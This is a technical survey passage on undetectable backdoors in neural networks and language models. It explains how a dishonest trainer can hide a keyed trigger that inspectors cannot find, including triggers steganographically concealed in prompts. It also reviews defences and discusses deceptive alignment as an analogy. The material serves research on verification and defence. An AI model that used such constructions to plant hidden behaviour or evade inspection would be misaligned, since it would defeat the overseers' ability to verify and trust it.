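- The first layer multiplies n inputs by a matrix of random bell-curve weights to produce m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. Training leaves this layer unchanged.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. They may stretch some distances more than others, but only up to a limited factor, the distortion.
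- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The backdoor's key provides a large change to the input that has almost no effect on the output, the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example, in which a small change has a large effect. A system that matches photographs by comparing a network's outputs might therefore count two different pictures as a match.

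The key is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1. The dishonest trainer draws the first layer's weights so that the key almost cancels out in each of the layer's m sums. Adding the key to an input changes all n of the input's numbers but barely changes the first layer's output, and the later layers can't magnify the difference much.

The theorem gives two guarantees. The first concerns the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks, which is the largest difference any test can achieve between how often it flags one kind and how often it flags the other, however much computation it uses. Apart from logarithmic factors, this distance is about √(m/n). The second concerns the backdoor's strength, which compares two distances between outputs. One is the smallest that an outsider can efficiently achieve with any two different inputs, and the other is the largest that the key ever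 leaves. The strength is the first divided by the second, and it is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × distortion)

For example, let n be 10,000 and m be 100. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the total variation distance is √(100/10,000), or 0.1. An inspector who sees one network, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, can guess correctly at most about 55% of the time. Since 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰ and √(nm) is 1,000, the strength is about 10²⁷ if the later layers preserve distances exactly. Distortion in those layers can make it much lower. The theorem uses leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative sums by a small number instead of replacing them with 0. With ten layers and a multiplier of 0.01, a common choice, the distortion could be as high as 10²⁰, which would leave a strength of about 10⁷.

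Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor by trying all 2ⁿ keys, because the search would also find a working key in an honest network. With so many possible keys, some almost cancel by chance. The dishonest trainer knows such a key, but nobody else can find one efficiently if lattice problems are hard. The backdoor's undetectability does not depend on this or any other unproved assumption.

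Choosing a key first and then a matrix to fit it makes matrices with many working keys more likely, and an inspector might notice this bias. The hardest part of the proof is showing that the bias is small. Bogdanov and colleagues do this by proving that the number of working keys varies little from matrix to matrix when m is much smaller than n.

They also describe a simple test that exploits the remaining difference. The inspector squares all the weights in the first layer and adds them up. In the example, the total averages 1,000,000 for an honest network and about 999,900 for a backdoored one, but it typically varies by about 1,400 between networks, so testing a single network reveals very little. Across 800 networks, each backdoored with its own key, the average total would be about two standard errors below the honest average. The test's advantage over guessing is not negligible in the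 cryptographic sense, so the backdoor doesn't strictly meet Goldwasser and colleagues' definition, although it resists detection even by inspectors with unlimited computing power.

Bogdanov and colleagues also trained a small network on 784-pixel pictures of clothing, which its first layer reduces to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's outputs was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. An altered picture of a boot produced an output much closer to the original's than a picture of another boot did. But the theorem guarantees nothing useful at this size, because its formulas give a total variation distance of about 0.57 and a strength below 1.

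Bogdanov and colleagues then tested single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted keys cancelled hundreds of millions of times more exactly than the best alternatives that three search algorithms found. This advantage is far larger than the theorem guarantees, but an inspector with unlimited computing power could detect keys that cancel so exactly. They think it plausible that efficient inspectors could not detect them, but leave the question open.

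The first constraint excludes networks whose training adjusts every layer, as it usually does for language models. The second excludes most classifiers, because their last step reduces many numbers to a few scores, which can bring distant points together. The theorem also has a benign use, since a trainer could show who made a network by revealing a key, or by proving knowledge of the key without revealing it.

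### Language models through obfuscation

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) uses indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) instead of the random layer. In its setting, honest developers train a network by any method and then obfuscate it before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. They convert the network into a circuit of logical operations, apply iO and convert the result back into a network. A dishonest developer does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit before applying iO.

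The backdoor opens when part of the input contains a secret string, the seed. The circuit does not store the seed itself. It stores a longer string that a pseudorandom generator computes from the seed, and no efficient test can tell such a string from a truly random one. If the seed has 128 bits and the stored string has 256, the proof goes as follows:

1. Replace the stored string with a truly random one. No efficient inspector can notice the change.
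2. There are only 2¹²⁸ seeds but 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so almost certainly no seed produces the new string. The backdoor can then never open.
3. The altered circuit now computes the same function as the honest one. Once they are padded to the same size, no efficient inspector can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

An efficient inspector therefore can't tell the original backdoored network from the honest one either. Kalavasis and colleagues also require a valid signature, which makes the backdoor for classifiers non-replicable.

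They explain why a 3-SAT formula would be a poor substitute for the generator. A developer could build a backdoor that opens for any solution to a formula, and give the honest network a formula that has no solution. But even if no efficient method solves every formula, an efficient method may solve the one the developer chose. Hiding a backdoor requires a problem that is hard on random instances, and nobody has shown this for 3-SAT. For the same reason, the NP-hardness of verification does not by itself show that anyone can hide a backdoor.

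For a language model, the seed has to be in the text of the prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function, which conceals a message in ordinary-looking text. For example, a correctly spelled word could stand for 0 and a common misspelling for 1, so 128 words could carry the seed. When the seed is present, the network behaves like a second, malicious language model hidden inside it. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open how to make the language-model backdoor non-replicable.

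The result's main limit is that the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits too. An inspector who expected ordinary language model weights could reject any network containing such a circuit. The theorem therefore has little relevance to developers who release their models without obfuscating them, as all developers do now. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

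*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extend this work to pre-trained image classifiers, under different assumptions and partly with experiments instead of proofs.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems differ in which networks they cover, who fails to detect the backdoor and what the proof takes for granted:

| Backdoor | Honest networks it imitates | Who can't detect it | Unproved assumption behind undetectability |
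|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any | Efficient testers with black-box access | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosine units | Efficient inspectors with white-box access | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU units | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Efficient inspectors with white-box access | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Shrinking first layer | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Any inspector, apart from a small advantage | None |
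| Obfuscated circuit | Any network after obfuscation | Efficient inspectors with white-box access | iO and one-way functions exist |

These results all assume a dishonest trainer who plants the backdoor and keeps the key. They show what such a trainer could hide, but do not imply that honest training would produce a backdoor by accident.

Three of the four white-box results also need a layer of random weights that training does not change. The trainer can hide the key in this layer, and its exact statistical distribution lets the proof define precisely what an honestly trained network looks like. Most networks also start with random weights, but training changes them in ways that nobody can describe exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor planted in the starting weights might not survive training, and they leave open whether anyone can build an undetectable one that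 does.

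## Can hidden behaviour be stopped without being found first?

The undetectability theorems concern an inspector who must judge a network before anyone uses it. But a backdoor does no harm until a trigger arrives, and by then the defender has the trigger as well as the network. A bank that can't tell whether its loan network has a backdoor might still notice that one application is suspicious. It might also process every application in a way that stops triggers from working, without learning whether any application contained one.

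### Checking one input at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study how to recognise a trigger when it arrives. They describe the problem as a game about programs that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses an original program from some class, such as all circuits of a certain size, and decides how likely each input is.
2. Chance draws one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
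3. The attacker chooses an altered program from the same class. It must give the opposite answer on the trigger, but a random input may have at most a probability ε of getting a different answer from the two programs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original program with a fresh random input, or the altered program with the trigger. The defender has white-box access and must work out which it is.

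The attacker knows the defender's method in advance, and the defender wins automatically if the altered program breaks the rules. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), calls this task "dynamic detection" and judging a model without any particular input "static detection". The undetectable backdoors rule out only efficient static detection.

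### How rare must the bad inputs be?

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which programs in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. The 40-bit networks with at most one bad input have a VC dimension of 1, because any single input can be good or bad but no network is bad on two inputs at once. Lookup tables that store a separate answer for each of 100 inputs have a VC dimension of 100.

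Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. Some method wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and some attacker can limit any method's probability of winning to at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 or 1/2, whichever is higher.

The lookup tables show where the threshold comes from. Suppose ε is 1/100, all 100 inputs are equally likely, and the attacker fills in the original table at random, then flips the trigger's entry. The altered table looks as random as the original, so the defender can only guess.

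If ε is 1/10,000, flipping an entry this way would break the rules, because it would affect 1% of inputs. The attacker's best option is to give 99 of the inputs a probability of 1/10,000 each and the last one the remaining 99.01%. Only the 99 rare inputs can then serve as triggers, and a random draw lands on one of them 0.99% of the time. A defender who accepts the common input and guesses on the rest wins about 99.5% of games.

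The defender can't infer one entry in a table from the others, but most useful classes have more structure, which the general method exploits by learning. The defender runs the suspect program on random inputs, learns a new program from the answers, and checks what it predicts for the suspect input. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at least a four-in-five chance of containing no altered ones, so the new program will usually resemble the original. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the result differs from the suspect program's answer.

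The sample has to be large enough to learn from, which requires many more than d examples, but small enough to miss the altered inputs. A sample can meet both conditions if ε is well below 1/d. Although altered inputs are harder to find by testing when they are rarer, this defence then becomes easier.

According to ARC, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a trillion parameters, the formula guarantees better odds than a coin toss only if ε is below about 1 in 30 trillion. ARC considers it reasonable to assume that hidden behaviour is rare compared with 1/d, since otherwise it would occur often during training and be removed.

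### Defenders with limited time

The method behind the general theorem takes exponential time, but a polynomial-time version exists for any class that is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. For such a class, a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples to find, with high probability, a program that is right on almost all inputs. The defender uses this algorithm in the same voting scheme, and the defence works as long as ε is below some inverse polynomial.

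Some classes of functions are easy to defend but hard to learn. In a large collection of random functions, any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no altered program that meets the rules. But nobody can learn a random function from a modest number of examples.

Polynomial-size circuits, which can compute essentially anything a neural network can, have no efficient defence if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. The attacker uses a pseudorandom function, which combines a secret key with an input to produce a bit that looks like a coin toss to anyone without the key. In some of these functions, the owner can "puncture" the key at one input. The punctured key still gives the right answer everywhere else but is no help in predicting the answer at that input. The proof then has three steps:

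1. The original program is an obfuscated circuit that contains the full key.
2. Replace the full key with one punctured at the trigger, and store the right answer for the trigger separately. The circuit still computes the same function, so iO hides the change.
3. Flip the stored answer. An efficient defender who noticed this could use the punctured key to tell the right answer from a random bit, which is infeasible.

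The two programs differ on a single input, yet an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing. The proof relies on an original program whose answers look random, so the defender has no independent idea of what the right answer would be. People who use a loan classifier or a chatbot often have some idea of what it should answer.

The attacker in this proof also writes the altered program directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a weaker attacker, who can influence training only through the labels on examples. If training can learn the trigger condition from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both sides could learn a condition that depended on one secret position, but neither could learn one based on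 a hard cryptographic problem. However, the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which are hard to get before an attack.

### Reading the mechanism

Decision trees can be defended by a method much faster than learning. A decision tree reads one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the bits the tree reads and reject any input for which it reads too many.

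For example, suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender rejects inputs that take 17 or more different questions. At most one input in 2¹⁷ reaches any given leaf that deep, so a random input reaches such a leaf less than 1% of the time. If the trigger took 16 questions or fewer in both the original and the altered tree, at least one input in 2³² (about 4.3 billion) would reach the same two leaves as the trigger, and the trees would disagree on all of these inputs. This can't happen if ε is below 1 in 2³². The trigger must therefore reach a deep leaf in at least one of the trees, probably the altered one.

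This defence runs the tree only once, while any learning algorithm needs many examples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it uses how the program reaches its answer, which is a structural property.

They have few other examples, and an obvious generalisation, looking for unusual signals inside a logical formula, fails on a formula that Thomas Read found. This formula differs from a simple one on a single input, but every gate in it receives each combination of signals at least an eighth of the time on random inputs. A defender would have to rewrite the formula to see the anomaly.

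### Random triggers and deceptive alignment

Defence would be impossible if the attacker could choose the trigger, because the attacker could take any two programs that disagree on a single input and call either one the original. The defender would have no way to tell which program was the original.

The attacker must choose the original program before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, with the 40-bit networks, the attacker could choose an original that misbehaves only on the trigger and an altered network that misbehaves only on some other random input. Whether the defender was given the original or the altered network, it would almost certainly have one bad input, and the input that came with it would be one on which the network behaves well.

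Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training in order to act differently later. The original program corresponds to a model that behaves well everywhere, and the altered program to a deceptively aligned one. The trigger corresponds to an input containing clues that training is over, and the attacker to ordinary training.

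They say the analogy fails because it assumes a random trigger. A deceptively aligned model would misbehave when its own reasoning indicated that it was safe to do so, and there is no reason to expect such inputs to be random. This particularly undermines the voting defence, which trains new models on the old one's outputs, because a process that produced one deceptive model might produce another. ARC adds that preferring more "normal" models may not help either, because deceptive strategies could be general enough for that preference to favour them.

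In another respect, developers have an advantage over the defender in the game, because they can observe the whole training process. Even in the circuit construction, anyone with the full key could easily recognise the trigger. ARC therefore proposes studying games in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation. It also hopes for mechanistic defences, which might detect whatever part of a network registers that training is over. That part would be active on the trigger but inactive on most other inputs. Such a defence would not depend on the trigger being random, but nobody has one for neural networks.

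### Averaging over noise

A defender who can't recognise triggers may still be able to disable them. Goldwasser and colleagues, whose 2022 paper introduced the undetectable backdoors, also described a defence based on randomised smoothing. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them and takes the most common answer. The noise may disrupt a trigger that depends on a tiny, precise change.

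Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, give the exact guarantee. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of noisy copies that produce the winning answer. No change to the input smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a bell curve lies to the left. If 84% of the copies agree, the protected distance is about one σ. If only 51% agree, it is about a fortieth of that.

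The defence works only if this distance exceeds the size of the attacker's change, which the defender may not know. Adding more noise increases σ but also blurs real differences between inputs, which lowers p and makes the network less accurate. A bank that added enough noise to hide every possible trigger might no longer be able to tell good applicants from bad ones.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a dishonest trainer can also corrupt the network's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input. The network then gives the wrong answer for most of the noisy copies too. Such a neighbourhood can be a tiny fraction of all inputs, so the network's overall accuracy barely changes.

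### Removing a backdoor blindly

The 2024 paper's alternative is to run the network on random inputs that may be far from the suspect one and work out the right answer from the results. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

Alam and Saalmann describe a simple version for polynomials. The simplest case is a straight-line rule, for example in arithmetic modulo 101, where numbers wrap round after 100. The defender knows that the correct answers follow a straight line, but not which one, and has a network that is right on at least five-sixths of inputs. To find the answer for 10, the defender draws a random step, say 20, and runs the network on 30 and 50. A straight line changes by the same amount with each step, so the answer for 10 is twice the answer for 30 minus the answer for 50. If the rule is 3x + 5, the network should return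 95 and 54. Twice 95 minus 54 is 136, which wraps round to 35, the correct answer for 10.

Each of the two inputs, taken separately, is equally likely to be any number, so an attacker gains very little by corrupting the answer for 10, or for all the numbers near it. Both answers are right at least two-thirds of the time, so the defender can repeat the procedure with new random steps and take the most common result. For a polynomial of degree d, the same method needs d + 1 points on a line.

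Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) extend this to real numbers, for correct answers that are close to a linear function or a polynomial. With 1,000 input numbers, their basic method for linear functions requires the network's error on most inputs to be 20,000 times smaller than the error the defender will accept in the final answer. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the accepted error, though an improved method prevents any systematic bias if the noise in the true data is not malicious.

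A defender can also rebuild an entire network if the correct answers depend mainly on a few parities, as they do when a shallow decision tree can compute them. A parity is whether some set of input bits contains an odd number of 1s. The defender finds the important parities by querying the suspect network, then measures the weight of each on fresh, trusted data. An attacker can't hide an important parity without making the network noticeably inaccurate, and can't influence the new weights.

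These methods need only black-box access, so obfuscation does not protect the backdoor. They also work however the bad behaviour arose, because the guarantee covers any network that is accurate enough on average, and the defender can check that accuracy on trusted examples. The theorem about circuits does not rule them out, because its proof lets the attacker choose which function counts as correct. These methods still let the attacker choose the trigger, but they require the correct answers to have a structure that the defender knows how to exploit.

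Nobody knows of a structure in language that would let a defender replace a suspicious prompt with random prompts whose answers together determine the right answer to the original. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language allows this in any meaningful way.

### When repair is easier than detection

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare two defences against harmful inputs. A detector must flag any input that the model would answer incorrectly. A mitigator must either give a correct answer, which it may work out itself, or flag the input. The paper assumes an honest trainer, so its results cover adversarial examples and jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) but not planted backdoors.

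For classification, a defender who can build either a detector or a mitigator can build the other. If the defender has a detector, they can use the model's own answer whenever the detector raises no flag. Because only one answer is correct, a mitigator can also serve as a detector by flagging every input on which its answer differs from the model's. This comparison doesn't work for generative tasks, where a question may have many good answers and two honest models asked for a poem will write different ones.

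Gluch and Goldwasser use several cryptographic assumptions to construct a generative task where mitigation is possible but detection is not. Every question has a level, and a valid answer to a level-k question is itself a question that is higher by at least about √k levels. Training a model to reach level k takes roughly k examples. An attacker can find a question just beyond a model's ability by feeding its answers back to it as new questions until it fails. Encryption hides the level, so no efficient detector can tell this question from an ordinary one, even with far more data than the trainer used.

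A mitigator can still answer the question by drawing fresh examples after receiving it and computing on it in encrypted form. If the model was trained on a million examples, the mitigator needs only about a thousand more, ignoring constant factors. The task is artificial. Even for classification, it is unclear whether detection and mitigation are equivalent when the trainer is dishonest.

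## What happens to these limits if the hardness assumptions fail?

Gluch and Goldwasser's result, like most theorems about hidden backdoors, assumes that certain problems are hard. Nobody has proved that any of them is. If one turned out to be easy, some limits on verification would disappear, while others might still hold but would no longer have a proof.

| Unproved assumption | Limits that depend on it |
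|---|---|
| None | Rice's theorem; the ambiguity of goals even when all behaviour is known; the failure of black-box testing to find a single bad input; the near-undetectability of the backdoor in a shrinking first layer |
| P and NP differ | No polynomial-time method verifies every finite network exactly |
| NP and coNP differ | Some safe networks have no short proof of safety |
| One-way functions exist | Inspectors who read the signature backdoor's code still can't open it |
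| Lattice problems are hard | Inspectors can't detect the backdoor in random cosine units; outsiders can't match the key to a shrinking first layer |
| Sparse PCA is hard | Inspectors can't detect the backdoor in random ReLU units |
| Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions exist | Inspectors can't detect the backdoor in an obfuscated circuit; no efficient defence recognises triggers for all polynomial-size circuits |

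If P equalled NP, then NP would equal coNP, one-way functions would not exist, and the lattice and sparse PCA problems would be easy. The reverse does not hold, since lattice problems could be easy even if P and NP differ.

### If P equalled NP

Most complexity theorists expect P and NP to differ. Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, cites fifty years of failed attempts to find efficient algorithms for many NP problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), advises readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. Still, supposing that P equals NP shows which limits come only from a shortage of computing time.

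If every NP problem could be solved in polynomial time, a verifier with white-box access could be sound, complete and tractable on finite networks, for any property that is quick to check on a single input. For such a property, "Does any input make this network misbehave?" is an NP problem, so the verifier could answer it in polynomial time. A "no" would certify the network as safe. After a "yes", the verifier could find a bad input by asking about one bit at a time. For the 40-bit network, that would take about 40 questions instead of 1.1 trillion runs.

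The same method could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long, as Fortnow points out in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026). This would help even with programs that run in an unlimited loop, where Rice's theorem applies. Rice's theorem would still rule out a procedure that is right about every program, but a verifier could find a safety proof for a particular program whenever a reasonably short one existed.

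One-way functions would fail because anyone could recover a hidden input one bit at a time, the same way the verifier finds a bad input. Anyone who could read the signature backdoor's public key could then forge a signature and activate the backdoor.

Detecting the other backdoors requires more than finding a bad input, because the inspector must tell which of two training procedures, honest or dishonest, produced the weights. If P equalled NP, the inspector could use a standard result to estimate, in polynomial time, what share of all possible random numbers would lead each procedure to produce exactly those weights. Guessing the procedure with the larger share is about as accurate as any test can be, however much computation it uses, so computational difficulty alone could no longer hide a backdoor.

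The backdoor in a shrinking first layer would remain undetectable, because honest and backdoored networks have almost the same statistical distribution. But its owner would lose the advantage of holding the key. Searching for a working key is an NP problem, so outsiders could find equally good ones and use them to exploit any network of this kind, even an honest one.

Recognising triggers as they arrive would also become feasible. Finding a circuit of a given size that fits a set of examples is an NP problem, so polynomial-size circuits could be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues' voting defence would then run in polynomial time, as long as altered inputs were rare enough.

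If P = NP, obfuscation would become easier in one respect, because an obfuscator could replace any program with the alphabetically first program of the same size and behaviour. Two programs of the same size that behaved alike would come out identical, so not even an inspector with unlimited computing power could tell which was the original. The programs for the three mice would all become the same program. This kind of obfuscation could not hide a bad input from an efficient search, but it would erase every structural difference between the originals. P = NP would therefore help much more with verifying semantic properties than with verifying goals on the structural reading, at least where someone had rewritten the program.

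Some limits would not change. A tester with black-box access could still search only the outputs of individual runs. Verifying some transformers on very long texts would still take more than polynomial time. Researchers would also be no closer to a formal definition of "honest".

A polynomial-time method might also be too slow to use. If it took n¹⁰ steps on a formula with n variables, a formula with 1,000 variables would take 10³⁰ steps. At a billion steps a second, the run would take more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

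### Worlds in between

In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, and nobody has proved which one we live in. In Algorithmica, P equals NP or something nearly as convenient is true. The other four differ in which kinds of hard problems exist.

In Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case, but efficient processes rarely produce hard examples. Training is an efficient process, so a polynomial-time verifier could handle most of the networks a given training method produces, though it would fail on some. Verification is still NP-hard in this world, so NP-hardness alone can't show that trained networks are hard to verify.

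In Pessiland, hard problems are easy to produce, but one-way functions do not exist, so nobody can reliably produce a hard problem together with its solution. Training might yield networks that nobody could verify, but a trainer who planted a bad input could not count on keeping it hidden from efficient inspectors. Oded Goldreich proved in 1990 that if two efficient procedures have noticeably different output distributions that no efficient test can tell apart, then one-way functions exist. Backdoors hidden only by computational difficulty are therefore impossible in Pessiland, even though P and NP differ there.

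Minicrypt has one-way functions, which are enough for the signature backdoor. Cryptomania also has public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. If the standard lattice assumptions are true, we live in Cryptomania. The known constructions of iO need further assumptions.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

One widely used hardness assumption failed in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds that for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. OpenAI's algorithm, as Computational Complexity reports, needs only about

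2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps, apart from a polynomial factor. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found without human input. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof of 18 pages, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The exponent in OpenAI's bound is n multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below cn for any constant c > 0. But the factor shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and still about 0.5 for 10⁷⁷. Szeider calculated that the algorithm just does exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Fortnow expects that no version of it will ever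 beat the method in today's practical solvers, which learn a new clause from each dead end to avoid repeating the mistake.

The refutation affects theorems that assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). For example, researchers had used ETH to argue that trying every group of k points is essentially the best way to find k mutually connected points in a network. That argument has lost its premise, though its conclusion may still be true. The same applies to any argument that used ETH to show that verifying a neural network takes exponential time. The NP-hardness proofs did not use ETH, so they still hold.

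The new algorithm also does not give a faster way to verify networks. According to Computational Complexity, it does not improve on existing algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Networks pose a similar difficulty, because a formula describing a network needs variables for its internal values as well as its inputs. If a network with 40 input bits required a formula with 1,000 variables, even an algorithm that halved the exponent would take 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, while trying every input would take 2⁴⁰ runs of the network.

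The assumptions behind iO also survive, although they too require more than polynomial hardness. Jain and colleagues assume that breaking each underlying problem takes at least about 2^(nᶜ) steps, where n is the problem's size and c is a constant above 0 that may be well below 1. They need this much hardness because the loss of security grows exponentially with the length of the program's input. If c is ½, for example, breaking a problem of size 16,384 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, so a somewhat larger problem can offset the loss for a program with 128 input bits.

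An assumption of this kind is much weaker than ETH. If n is a million and c is ½, it requires only that an attack take at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. OpenAI's bound for a formula of that size, again ignoring constants, is about 2⁹⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰, far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so it does not threaten the assumption. Breaking such assumptions in general would require a 3-SAT algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, and Computational Complexity notes that the new result does not come close to this.

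### New attacks on structured lattices

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, which have a repeating algebraic pattern that lets cryptographers use smaller keys. A lattice's rank is its number of structured components, and its degree, n, is the size of each. For a fixed rank, the attack takes n^O(log n) steps, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). This is quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time but far faster than exponential time. If n is 1,024, n^(log n) is 2¹⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴.

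Before the paper appeared, Aaronson concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that these structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers. In a later update, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), he added that the computation required also grows exponentially with a polynomial of the rank. This matters because the main encryption standard increases security by raising the rank while keeping the degree at 256. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimates that attacking even its smallest version this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the attack needs a much higher degree than any standard uses.

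The theorems about undetectable backdoors assume that problems on unstructured lattices are hard. A dishonest trainer draws the weights for each hidden unit separately, so they have no repeating algebraic pattern for the new attack to exploit. The lattice assumption behind Jain and colleagues' obfuscator is also unstructured. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattice cryptography, quantum or classical, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind this cryptography. The Cryptography Incident Review Group regards this as meaningful evidence that such systems are secure. A failed search is hard to weigh without knowing how thorough it was, and the group asks AI laboratories to report what they tried and how much effort they spent.

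The proof for random cosine units rules out an efficient inspector only if lattice problems have no efficient quantum algorithm. A quantum attack on unstructured lattices would therefore undermine the proof, even if nobody had built a large quantum computer. An efficient inspector might still be impossible, but the proof would no longer show that.

### Undisclosed weaknesses

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, but they said the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and do not affect the US post-quantum standards.

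The announcement might matter for iO, because Jain and colleagues also rely on an assumption about pairings, a way of combining hidden exponents in groups built from elliptic curves. The assumption is roughly that, given two hidden numbers, nobody should be able to tell their hidden product from a hidden random number. Much of the internet's current cryptography also uses elliptic curves, though usually without pairings. Outsiders can't tell from the statement whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves at all, so they don't know whether the pairing assumption is affected.

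If the pairing assumption failed, this construction of iO would lose its security proof, but another construction might still work. The lattice-based backdoors would be unaffected, and the signature backdoor would remain possible as long as any one-way function exists.

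## Do worst-case results apply to networks produced by ordinary training?

Even if all the hardness assumptions are true, the theorems that depend on them show only that some networks resist verification. Ordinary training might never produce such a network. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* separates three problems that are easy to confuse:

- Given any network at all, decide whether some input makes it misbehave. This is NP-hard.
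- Given a network from either an honest or a dishonest trainer, decide which trainer produced it. For some training methods, no efficient inspector can do this if the hardness assumptions hold.
- Given a network from an honest trainer, decide whether it happens to contain a hidden bad behaviour. The essay reports a conjecture that this is easy.

Only the last problem concerns ordinary training, and nobody has settled the conjecture. There is a similar hope behind the no-coincidence conjecture, which is roughly that very surprising behaviour in a program always has a short explanation.

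### Functions that gradient descent struggles to learn

The first argument against applying the theorems is that nobody is hiding anything in ordinary training. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that cryptography rarely appears by accident. Nearly all known cryptographic systems do exact arithmetic in rigid mathematical structures, and small changes can destroy their security. Networks that learn from noisy data can't easily express such arithmetic.

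Gradient descent, the usual training method, has trouble learning even some much simpler functions. At each step it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's average error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. This works only if the error falls slightly as the network gets slightly closer to the correct one.

That link does not hold for parity problems. Suppose each input has 1,000 random bits, and the correct answer is 1 if a secret set of those bits contains an odd number of 1s. A guess at the set that is wrong about even one bit gives the correct answer on exactly half of all inputs, which is no better than chance. Getting closer to the right set therefore does not improve accuracy until the guess is perfect. Other methods can solve the problem easily, because each example gives a linear equation about which bits are in the set. With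 about 1,010 examples, a computer can almost always solve for the whole set in seconds.

Gradient descent fails here because it averages over examples. In the 1990s, Michael Kearns studied "statistical query" learners, which never see individual examples and can only ask for averages over all of them, each with a small error. A gradient is an average of this kind. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible secret sets, and the answers for any two of them are uncorrelated. If the error in each average is 0.001, at most a million sets can therefore give an average distinguishable from the one random answers would give. Each average rules out at most a million sets, so the learner needs about 10²⁹⁵ averages.

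*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves a similar limit for gradient descent. Any network of polynomial size, whatever its starting weights, still does essentially no better than guessing after being trained for fewer than 2^(n/10) steps on the parity of a random subset of n bits. This holds if n is large enough, the updates are not enormous and each step includes a little random noise. If 1,000 bits is large enough, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which at a billion steps a second would take nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. The noise can be as small as 10⁻¹⁵, roughly the rounding error in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic.

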